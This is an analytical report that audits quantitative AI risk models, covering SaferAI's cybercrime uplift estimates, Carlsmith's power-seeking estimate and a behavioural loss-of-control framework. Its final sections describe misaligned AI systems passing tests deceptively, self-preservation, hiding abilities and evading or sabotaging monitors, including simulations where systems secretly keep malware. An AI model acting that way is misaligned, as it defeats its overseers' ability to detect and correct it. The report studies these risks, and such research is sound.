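Both studies weighted every panellist equally. SaferAI's simulation draws on each expert equally often, and the other study's median counts each answer once. Roger Cooke, whose work contributed one of the protocols in the European food-safety guidance, developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well.

Cooke's method starts with test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

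The analyst then measures how far the expert's results depart from that pattern. If *s* stands for the observed share in each interval and *p* for the expected share, the departure is

I = Σ *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

With *N* questions, 2*N*I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

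| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest interval | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Second interval | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Third interval | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Highest interval | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| 2*N*I | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers but contained only four. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance about two times in a thousand.

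An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. The method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would still receive more than 99% of the weight.

Neither study used this method. Murray and colleagues gave their experts "simple calibration exercises" as practice, but they don't report scoring the results or using them as weights. The rank correlations described above can't replace such scoring because they compare the experts with one another, not with known answers.

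Weighting experts by their performance on test questions could change the result a lot. In the pilot study, one group's mean for the hardest task was nearly twice the other's. If the experts in one group had scored much higher on the test questions, the weighted estimate would have been close to that group's mean and far from the published mean.

Suitable test questions are hard to find. General knowledge about cybersecurity is a poor guide to whether somebody can judge the effects of AI, and few answers about those effects are known, though trials can supply some. For example, the experts and forecasters surveyed alongside the 2025 laboratory trial expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, but the trial found no such increase. In the biological study, most experts expected language models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in a 2025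 test. Biologists thus overestimated how much AI would help novices in one case and underestimated how fast it was improving in the other. Two questions are far too few for Cooke's method, but modellers could collect more by asking their panels to predict the result of every trial before it ends.

### Language models as estimators

SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than the team could get from people. Earlier research had found that language models could make reasonable forecasts, though not better ones than skilled humans. The team therefore used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the parameters in all nine scenarios, and could compare its estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario.

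The methodology paper describes two stages. In the first, the language model analyses a benchmark task and describes what else an AI system could do if it could solve that task. In the second, it receives this analysis along with details of the attacker, the target, the attack step and the baseline. It must consider the lowest and highest plausible values, weigh the arguments, criticise its own answer and give a final estimate with a range and a short reason.

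The team repeated this for five "personas", descriptions of imaginary experts that it added to the prompt to vary the answers. The personas were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Murray and colleagues' cyber report lists the last one under the heading of software developer, but its name and background are those of a compliance officer.

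The persona descriptions contain instructions about how to judge. The network defender makes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer is averse to risk. None of the cyber report's five personas attacks systems for a living, although the sample persona in the methodology paper is a "red team" operator, someone whom companies pay to break into their networks. An auditor would want to know whether including that persona would have raised the estimates.

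The wording of the main prompt may have had a similar effect. The version in the methodology paper includes a reminder that AI systems make errors, that people lose time fixing them, and that this makes failure more likely. It also includes an instruction to consider "potential decreases due to errors" when choosing the lowest plausible value. In the espionage scenario, the model gave slightly lower values for several parameters with current AI, which together reduced the total risk considerably. Its stated reason was that AI tools would cause friction for skilled attackers. This may be true, but the prompt had suggested it. When a human expert gave an estimate below the baseline, Murray and colleagues suspected an oversight.

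They give a second cause for the apparent fall in risk. Where the baseline had a wide, skewed range, the model often replaced it with a narrower, more symmetric one, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the fall therefore comes from the shape of the ranges, though a modeller who read only the totals might conclude that AI protects defence companies from spies.

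### Comparing the model with the human panel

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower than theirs. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's in some cases.

The total can differ so much because the gaps multiply. If the model's estimate were 6% lower than the human one at each of the five technical steps, the chance of a successful attack would be 27% lower (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73). If it were also 50% lower for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage, the total would be about a tenth of the human one (0.73 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.09). The totals can therefore be far apart even when the probabilities agree closely, because most of the gap comes from the other parameters.

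Murray and colleagues conclude that the published results for total risk may be too low. That would follow if the human panel is closer to the truth, but nobody knows whether it is. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates to compare with, and the gap in the ninth can't be used to correct them because the gap could differ for phishing or sabotage.

The model's personas also agreed with one another more than the people did. On extortion, where the human experts were deeply divided, the summary of the personas' reasons describes a strong consensus that AI makes almost no difference. The five answers came from one model, so they are not independent opinions, and Murray and colleagues accept that the personas may have been too similar. A narrow spread in the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore hide disagreements that a human panel would have shown.

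Sometimes the language model gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system. In the published table, the most likely chance of successful extortion is 34% with current AI and 30% with AI that solves all the selected tasks, while the range hardly changes. This contradicts the instruction that the more capable system can also do everything the weaker one can. One possible reason is that the language model saw one task at a time and judged how relevant it looked. The human experts saw all five together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily.

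The team ran four tests before using the model at scale. It checked whether the model could predict how long human teams had needed for Cybench tasks, whether its estimates rose with task difficulty, whether they responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defences, and whether they resembled those of human experts. The results were broadly positive, but each test has limits. The first compared the model's predictions with known answers, but Cybench's solve times had been public since 2024, so the model may have seen them in training. The second and third show only that the model's answers are coherent. In the fourth, two groups of humans disagreed and the model matched only one of them.

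### One human reviewer

One cybersecurity expert checked all the uplift values from the language model for implausible ones. The ransomware scenario alone has 500 estimates, one for each combination of ten parameters, ten benchmark tasks and five personas. The cyber report does not list the values the reviewer questioned or describe what the team did about them.

Murray and colleagues tested whether such reviews work, though on baseline values. They warned a reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, then gave him twelve probabilities. They had secretly falsified three of these, along with the reasons given for them.

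| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values in the right direction, which is encouraging. But his objections to the first two were mild, and the false numbers may have influenced his own suggestion of 60%. The paper shows only his comments on the false values. If he also called several of the nine genuine values too high, his objections would be weaker evidence that he could tell false values from genuine ones. A reviewer with hundreds of values to check and no warning would probably do worse.

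### The problem of circularity

Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models can be criticised as circular, and the criticism applies fairly strongly to SaferAI's risk model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench defines "current AI" for half of the risk model's inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then estimates how much a system at that level would help criminals. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty and generated the expert profiles that the estimator role-played. If these models share an error about hacking, it could affect several stages, which would then appear to confirm one another.

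Anthropic trained the language model used as the estimator, and it also sells systems whose risk the model is estimating. Nothing in the papers suggests that the company influenced the estimates, but a human expert from Anthropic would have to declare their connection to the company, and a parameter record should include the same information for the model.

A language model's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the model learns from what people have written. If most published articles exaggerate or understate the use of AI in ransomware, the model and the experts who read those articles may make the same error.

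The estimates may still be useful, since an AI system could in principle judge the effects of AI well, just as a surgeon can judge the risks of surgery. But the objection is a reason to demand outside checks. SaferAI could give the same prompts to models from several developers, which would expose a bias peculiar to one company but not a bias they all share. A better check is to compare predictions with results that did not exist when the model was trained. Murray and colleagues hope to do this by registering predictions about uplift studies in advance.

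### What to keep from each run

A language model has one advantage over a human expert for auditing purposes, which is that modellers can record everything it received and produced. They need to keep:

- the exact version of the model, since a developer may change what a product name refers to
- the complete prompts, with the persona, the task description and the baseline filled in
- the settings, including the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are
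- every output, including the intermediate analysis and any answers that the team discarded
- any changes that a human reviewer made

Every output should be saved because the answers vary from one run to the next. SaferAI set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage variety and made only one estimate for each persona, so nobody can tell whether two personas' estimates differ because of their descriptions or by chance. Running each persona twenty times would separate the effect of the description from chance. Saving the outputs also helps auditors, who can't repeat a run once the developer withdraws the model but can still check the saved answers.

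SaferAI has published part of this. The methodology paper gives the temperature and the prompts for estimating probabilities. It contains no code and no prompts for estimating quantities, where the model differed most from people. The cyber report describes all five personas and gives combined values for the ransomware scenario, but not the individual answers. The two papers therefore only partly fulfil SaferAI's promise to release the code and prompts "in the near future".

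The printed prompt tells the model to assume that the date is June 2025, several months before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the team kept this line in its final runs, the model was estimating the effects of "current AI" while told to assume a date before that AI was released.

### Whether such probabilities are worth having

Some critics think careful records can't make such numbers reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people trust a number more than a verbal judgement because numbers usually come from a sound method, but that a probability may be only a guess. In a preface to a 2026 edition, they wrote that estimates of existential risk from AI are still "not the result of a validated model or method".

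A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by estimating a risk from similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases, and the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are poor guides to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also work from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do when they estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no such theory exists for AI.

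They conclude that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. They don't object to companies or academics making such forecasts. They limit the argument to existential risk and consider numerical forecasts useful in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel that makes predictions about AI.

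Ransomware is a much easier case than extinction because it has happened thousands of times, so modellers can estimate the baseline from past attacks, even though the data are patchy. But they have neither past cases nor a tested theory from which to estimate the uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their parameters. The criticism therefore applies to their uplift estimates almost as strongly as to estimates of extinction.

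Supporters of quantification reply that describing risks only in words is worse. A statement that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction that losses will rise tenfold will look mistaken if they stay the same. Exact figures also help experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects the same attackers to succeed twice as often.

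The reply is persuasive, but it depends on publishing the reasoning behind the estimates. The pilot study did this, so readers can see why the two groups disagreed and calculate how much the disagreement matters. In the larger study, a critic who thinks the estimate for extortion is too high can't find out who gave it or why. Only the people who were in the discussion can use those numbers to locate disagreement.

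The reply also doesn't resolve the objection about legitimacy. Eliciting numbers shows exactly where experts disagree, which is useful for research and for deciding which evaluation to build next, but it doesn't justify basing a law or a fine on the experts' average. To do that, a regulator would need evidence that the people or models behind the numbers have been right before on similar questions, and neither of SaferAI's panels has such a record yet.

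### Grades on the three tests

These grades apply to the uplift estimates in SaferAI's cyber models, as an auditor with the published papers would find them.

| Test | Human experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace back | Partly met. The report describes the procedure and summarises the reasons for each parameter, but gives no individual estimates. | Partly met. The papers name the model and print the personas and some prompts, but not the individual answers. |
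| Recompute | Not met. An auditor has neither the experts' estimates nor a table of their combined values. | Not met. The code and the individual answers are missing, and a new run would give different numbers. |
| Trace forward | Partly met. The estimates affect ten parameters in one scenario. An auditor can return all ten to their baselines, but can't remove a single expert. | Partly met. The model's estimates affect all nine scenarios, and eight of them have no human estimates to fall back on. |

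SaferAI could improve most of these grades without new research. A spreadsheet of the nine experts' final estimates and reasons, under anonymous labels, would let an auditor recalculate the human results. The language model's saved answers would let the auditor recalculate the results for the other eight scenarios.

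## From recorded inputs to the published risk figure

An auditor with every expert's answers would still need to know how SaferAI combined them. The team multiplied parameters, fitted curves to estimates and drew random samples from the curves. Each operation involves choices that can change the total.

### The baseline by multiplication

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, an outsider can repeat a complete calculation. Murray and colleagues print the most likely baseline value of each parameter. They put two preparatory steps at 100%, and the other nine multiply to

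0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

With 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year and $815,000 in damage per successful attack, the expected loss is about $104 million a year. The published figure is $102 million because the team rounded the damage to $0.8 million.

The appendix also gives a reason for each value, so an auditor can change a source and see the effect. Most of the damage is the $650,000 cost of recovery, which comes from the 2025 edition of a survey by the security company Sophos. In the 2024 edition, the cost for companies of roughly this size was $1.5 million. Using that figure would raise the total to about $213 million, as large an effect as doubling the number of criminals.

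To check its result against outside data, the team scaled up the modelled ransoms to all the criminals in this business and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an independent estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the ransom figure, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. The check also can't confirm the individual factors, because halving the success rate and doubling the number of attempts would give the same total.

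### What each step assumes

Multiplying the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the attackers have already completed the earlier ones. For three steps, the rule is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2)

Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded and that the AI system has reached a given benchmark level. They argue that this gives the same result as assuming that every earlier step succeeded, because failure at any step ends the attack.

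The argument works if reaching a step means having passed all the earlier ones. But the team also writes that the steps in the formula need not follow the order of a real attack. An expert told only that the attackers have administrator rights might picture criminals who bought a password, when the attackers in the scenario broke in through a web application. A parameter record should therefore list every earlier success the expert was told to assume.

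Some steps also contain alternatives. If attackers can try two techniques and need only one to work, the team adds the two probabilities of success and subtracts their product. Two techniques that each work half the time then give the step a 75% chance of success. This formula assumes that the techniques fail independently. If the same security software blocks both, the true figure could be as low as 50%.

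### Fitting a curve to three numbers

The simulation needs a whole distribution for each parameter, so the team fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For probabilities it uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups it uses the PERT distribution, a form of the beta distribution with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

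(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The mean matters because SaferAI reports uplift as the mean risk with AI divided by the mean baseline risk. Suppose an expert's minimum for some quantity is 10, the best guess is 20 and the maximum is 120. The mean is (10 + 80 + 120) / 6 = 35. If the best guess stays at 20 but the minimum is 15 and the maximum is 25, the mean is (15 + 80 + 25) / 6 = 20, and the expected risk is 43% lower.

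The fit also depends on what the ends of the range mean. Because SaferAI's experts attach a confidence level to each range, the ends are percentiles and the fitted curve extends beyond them. If 10 and 120 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the fitted maximum is nearly 230 and the mean is about 52. An auditor who had the three numbers but didn't know how the team interpreted them could be wrong by half.

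Beta distributions raise another problem, because they have two adjustable parameters and the team has three numbers to match. Usually no curve fits all three exactly, so the modeller needs a rule for deciding which numbers to miss and by how much. The baseline range for the step in which attackers communicate with the machines they control ends at 100%, but no beta distribution with any spread can have its 95th percentile there. The simulated values for this step end at about 97%. The report names the families of curves but gives neither the fitting rule nor the fitted parameters.

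The simulated values for two steps also differ from their baselines. The baseline for mapping the network ("discovery") is 85%, with a range of 70% to 95%. For carrying data out ("exfiltration"), it is 85%, with a range of 70% to 90%. Both meet the team's 85% cut-off, so experts did not estimate them again. Yet in the simulated results, discovery has a most likely value of 81% and a range of 71% to 88%, while exfiltration has 91% and a range of 73% to 97%. The upper ends would match much better if the two steps had been swapped. A swap wouldn't change the product of the probabilities, but the inputs may have changed for some other reason.

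More importantly, the team entered averages as its best guesses for the most likely values. For the recovery cost, it looked for a mean, found one of $650,000 in a Sophos survey, and entered that as the most likely value, with a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million. A PERT distribution that matches these three numbers has a mean of about $830,000, more than a quarter above the survey's mean. The most likely ransom, $165,000, is also an average, since the team multiplied a mean payment of $550,000 by 30%, the share of victims who pay.

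### Drawing from one expert at a time

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every parameter from that expert's distributions. This preserves any general optimism or pessimism in an expert's estimates.

The rule can change the total considerably. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups and a 5% chance of success, while another expects 40 groups and a 20% chance. If every group attacks once, the first expects 0.5 successful attacks and the second expects 8, for an average of 4.25. Averaging each parameter first gives 25 groups and a 12.5% chance, or about 3.1 successful attacks. Under SaferAI's rule, the second expert accounts for 94% of the total, so an auditor would want to know who that expert is and why they gave those estimates.

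SaferAI's human panel seems to have had a similar imbalance. In the chart comparing the panel with the language model, the panel's mean risk estimate lies above the middle half of the simulated results. At least three quarters of the runs therefore gave a lower risk than the published mean, which depends heavily on the high estimates.

The error bars in these charts show the middle half of the results with AI, divided by the mean baseline, so they leave out uncertainty about the baseline. The distributions also describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, while actual losses would vary around that average from year to year. For the small-company scenario with current AI, the 95th percentile is about $1.7 billion. Under the model, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is higher, which is different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year. In the methodology paper, Murray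 and colleagues give the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount as an example of what such models can provide. To calculate that, a modeller would also have to simulate how losses vary from year to year.

Rare disasters are another weak point. A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, but Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a "fat tail", in which a few catastrophic attacks account for much of the total. They suggest modelling such attacks separately in future.

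### Why AI appears to reduce some risks

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model's estimate of total risk with current AI is below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model rating AI tools as a hindrance to attackers, and partly to its narrower ranges.

In the PERT example, if an estimator who thinks AI makes no difference repeats the best guess of 20 but narrows the range to 15 to 25, the new estimate appears to show a 43% cut in risk. Such effects multiply across the four main factors, all of which fell in the espionage scenario. If narrower ranges lowered the mean of each factor by only 10%, the total would fall by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

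The same effect probably hides some uplift in other scenarios. At least one factor also fell in the scenarios on data breaches, selling stolen access and flooding websites with traffic, but other factors rose enough to outweigh the reductions. The published totals for these scenarios may therefore be too low, even though they are above the baseline and look plausible.

The report doesn't separate the two causes, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall reflects an opinion about AI. The team could find out by rerunning the simulation with the language model's best guesses and the baseline's relative ranges. If the espionage risk still fell, the best guesses themselves would imply that AI hinders spies. Alternatively, the team could ask for the change directly, for example "10% more attempts than without AI", and apply it to the whole baseline distribution. An estimate of no change would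 then leave the risk unchanged.

### Misleading comparisons in the published results

For the small-company scenario, the report lists the most likely value and a 90% range for each parameter with AI. It doesn't give mean values or a simulated baseline for comparison. A reader who takes the baseline from the other appendix can easily get the comparison wrong.

| Quantity | Baseline, by multiplication | Current AI, most likely simulated value | Current AI, by multiplication |
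|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Expected annual loss | $104 million | $103 million | $258 million |

The fair comparison is between the first column and the last, which is calculated here from the simulated values for the separate parameters. It shows losses rising about two and a half times. Comparing the first two columns would wrongly suggest that AI cuts attackers' success by three quarters and leaves losses unchanged, because those columns contain different kinds of numbers. When several uncertain quantities are multiplied, one low draw pulls down the whole product, so the most likely product is usually far below the product of the most likely values.

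This still differs from the uplift that Murray and colleagues report, because they compare means, which they show only as bars in a chart. They warn that combining most likely values across experts and parameters is statistically unsound.

The ransom figures are also easy to misread. The value with current AI is about $627,000, roughly 14% above the comparable baseline of $550,000. The listed baseline is $165,000, which would make it look as if AI nearly quadrupled ransoms. That figure already allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay, while the simulation appears to handle the chance of payment separately.

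### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

The numbers an auditor has to trace depend on the model's structure. A fault tree combines causes through "gates". At an AND gate, the event happens only if all the inputs happen. With five independent inputs, the modeller needs five probabilities, but no source for the gate, because it is a logical rule.

A Bayesian network can represent more complicated relationships, but it needs more probabilities. If a yes/no variable depends on five other yes/no variables, those five have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Without further restrictions, the modeller needs a probability for each combination, and an auditor has 32 records to check. Many of those records will describe combinations that no expert has ever seen.

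SaferAI avoids this by making each step depend on only one earlier step and one benchmark. If the earlier step fails, the attack is over, so that case needs no estimate. Five steps then require five probabilities at each benchmark level. If a step depended on both benchmarks, with five levels each, it would need 25 estimates instead of 5.

This simplification limits what the risk model can calculate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the overall chance of a successful attack but not, in general, the chance of success at one step given the outcome of another. For example, it can't estimate how often attackers who fail to gain administrator rights would find another way to spread through the target's computers, because the model treats that failure as the end of the attack. A company deciding where to spend its security budget might want that estimate, since attackers often look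 for a way round a new defence.

Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley claim that a Bayesian network's graph makes risk estimates "traceable back to their root causes", and that an analyst can work backwards from an outcome to the factors most likely to have produced it. They find fault trees too static for AI systems that keep changing. They also note that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data. SaferAI, however, runs a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network using experts' estimates.

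Their claim about traceability holds for the model's structure. An arrow from an AI system's autonomy to the scale of attacks shows that the modeller believes one affects the other, and a critic can dispute that belief. But the arrow doesn't justify the strength of the effect, which is set by the probabilities behind it. Those probabilities need sources as much as the inputs of a fault tree do.

The Berkeley paper does not supply such sources. Its networks, including one for whether an employee opens a malicious email, are illustrations. Its tables list kinds of evidence that could inform the variables, such as red-team tests and threat intelligence, but give no sourced probabilities. The text does cite relevant measurements, including a study of automated phishing in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link, against 12% for traditional messages. A modeller would still have to decide how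 far these rates apply to other companies and AI systems. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

They do describe how a network could combine experts' opinions with later data, by treating an opinion as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts a phishing success rate at 30%, and 6 of 10 new attempts succeed. If the opinion counts as 20 observations, the updated estimate is (6 + 6) / 30 = 40%. If it counts as 5, the estimate is (1.5 + 6) / 15 = 50%. An auditor would need a record of the opinion, the data, the weight given to the opinion, and the reason for that weight.

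### When parameters depend on one another

Using benchmark levels accounts for some of the dependence between steps, because a more capable AI system can raise several probabilities at once. It doesn't account for dependence caused by other shared factors, such as the attackers' skill or the quality of the victim's defences.

In the ransomware baseline, for example, the reasons given for three steps (running malicious code, mapping the network and moving between machines) all cite evidence that about half of companies have XDR, software that looks for signs of intruders across a network. But companies with XDR should stop more attacks at the first of these steps. If half of companies have XDR, and running code succeeds against 30% of them and 70% of the rest, then only 30% of the companies where attackers get through will have it. An expert estimating the later steps should therefore start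 from 30%, because starting from half would make those steps look too hard. Murray and colleagues do avoid this kind of double counting for backups.

The appendix attributes the XDR figure once to two named authors and twice to "Expert insights", with the same percentages and the same caveat each time. These citations probably refer to one source. If so, an auditor who withdrew that source under one name would miss the citations under the other.

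Dependence between the two benchmarks also matters. Modellers can give the network a range of possible scores for each, to allow for uncertainty about future AI. Suppose each benchmark has an even chance of a high score, and each high score doubles the risk. If the scores are independent, there is a 25% chance that the risk quadruples. If they always rise together, the chance is 50%. The average risk rises much less, from 2.25 to 2.5 times the baseline, so publishing only averages would hide most of the effect.

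The simulation also doesn't link the four main factors, so it leaves out the reactions of criminals and defenders that answers to a broad question can reflect. Murray and colleagues omit defenders' responses because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Some of the missing links could raise the total and others could lower it, and the published results don't show which effect would be larger.

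### The files an outsider needs

To reproduce a simulated result, an outsider needs the inputs, the fitted curves, the code and the random seed, which is a number that makes the computer repeat the same random draws. The seed matters least, because with SaferAI's 100,000 runs, even a distribution whose standard deviation is three times its mean would give a mean accurate to about 1%. The fitted curves matter far more, since different fits to the same best guess changed the results in the examples above by a third or more.

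The table shows what the SaferAI papers contain and how the models do on two of the audit tests.

| | Ransomware, small companies | Other eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Baseline values with reasons. Estimates with AI only as combined results. | No full set of baseline values |
| Fits | Families of curves, but no fitted parameters | The same |
| Code | Promised separately | Promised separately |
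| Random seed | Not given | Not given |
| Recompute | Partly met. The $102 million baseline is reproducible, but the simulated uplift is not. | Not met. An auditor has neither the inputs nor the code. |
| Trace forward | Partly met. An auditor can change a baseline source and recalculate the $102 million, but not the uplift. | Partly met. All eight depend on the two benchmarks and the language model, but an auditor can't calculate new totals. |

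Murray and colleagues also promise an interactive tool for viewing the results. It would help readers explore the scenarios, but the grade for recomputing would rise only if the tool came with the individual estimates and the fitting code.

Neither test applies to the Berkeley networks, which illustrate a method and don't produce a risk estimate. GovAI's epidemic model does better than SaferAI's model on both tests, largely because its central estimate needs no fitted curves or random draws. SaferAI's simulation represents uncertainty more fully, but outsiders can check only the version that leaves out uncertainty until the team releases the files.

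## Loss-of-control estimates and the evidence behind them

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, and they find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain control. Modellers have much less evidence for these scenarios than for misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases.

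Modellers also have no agreed list of steps like the one MITRE ATT&CK provides for cyberattacks. The estimates discussed below divide the danger into six premises, three factors or eight pathways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows the six premises closely but not exactly. It also lists a precondition that some AI systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

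Loss-of-control risk is also harder to test for. A weak system can't fake a high score on a hacking benchmark, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces human civilisation's potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in his argument assumes that the earlier premises are true.

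| Premise | Probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research and expert opinion |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Developers don't directly control a system's objectives, but training and testing may remove many problems |
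| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Less responsible developers may take the risk, though earlier warnings could prompt a response |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Damage on that scale is still far from complete loss of power |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | It would very probably ruin humanity's long-term prospects |

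The product is about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

All six probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgement. He discusses most of the premises at length, but no dataset or test result determines any of the numbers. He doesn't set out the forecast behind premise 1, and he writes that he hasn't thought about premise 6 very much. He also discloses that he worked on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and that the people he discussed the subject with most were mainly already worried about it. A parameter record would list both facts under interests.

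When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Fairly moderate changes can produce this range, since six premises at 46% each give 1% and six at 86% each give 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

Adding premises also tends to lower the result, because people hesitate to put any premise close to 100%. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give about 4.6%. The shorter argument covers every case that the longer one covers, so its result should be no lower than the longer one's 5.1%, but the gap is small enough to come from rounding. Some catastrophes could happen if one of the six premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these.

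In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report still gives the original six probabilities, so an auditor can't tell which of them he changed. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would give 10.3% and mean that he had become much more pessimistic about the technical problem. Raising premise 3 to 60% and premise 5 to 55% would give 10.6% and mean that he also had less confidence in people's ability to contain the damage.

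### A score from 29 tests

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* uses tests of existing systems instead of judgements about the future. It draws on theories of crime in which harmful behaviour requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control. The researchers, mostly from Tsinghua University, divide these three factors into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 sets of test tasks.

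| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage of the monitor |

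Each task gives a score between 0 and 1, where higher means riskier. The researchers average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three factors. Suppose a system's five motive scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so M is 0.38. Its capability scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so C is 0.60, and its evasion scores are 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so E is 0.40. The loss-of-control score is then

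0.38 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.09

The 13 real systems tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The scores did not depend on general ability alone. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini was more prone to failure in simulations. Three Qwen models had motive scores 18% to 33% higher with extended reasoning than without it.

Averaging can hide an extreme result. If the invented system's sabotage score rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the highest possible, its overall score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13. A system that always defeated its monitor on the sabotage tests would still have an overall score within the range of the 13 real systems.

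Some of the tasks also measure behaviour that is usually harmless or useful. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a system asks for clarification when a user's request is ambiguous, so a system that guesses without asking gets a lower risk score. Half of the autonomy score, and a sixth of C, comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs. If the invented system's result on that benchmark rose from 0.6 to 0.9, C would rise by 0.05 and the overall score by about 8%, even if nothing else about the system had changed.

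### Checking the score in simulations

The researchers checked whether the score predicts failures in 400 simulated cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). In one scenario, a system short of memory can shut down a competing program. In another, it can secretly keep a copy of malware it was supposed to destroy. A case counts as a failure only if the system carries out the risky act and its monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

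Across the 13 systems, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. The score is useful for deciding which systems to examine first, but it explains only about a third of the variation across individual pairs of system and scenario, where the correlation was 0.57 (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

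Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers built the simulations. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same framework, and some of the 29 tests already measure whether a system can get past a monitor. The published excerpts also include instructions that push systems towards the risky act. In the malware scenario, they describe hiding a copy before deleting the original. A system that fails there may be obeying a harmful instruction more than acting on a motive of its own.

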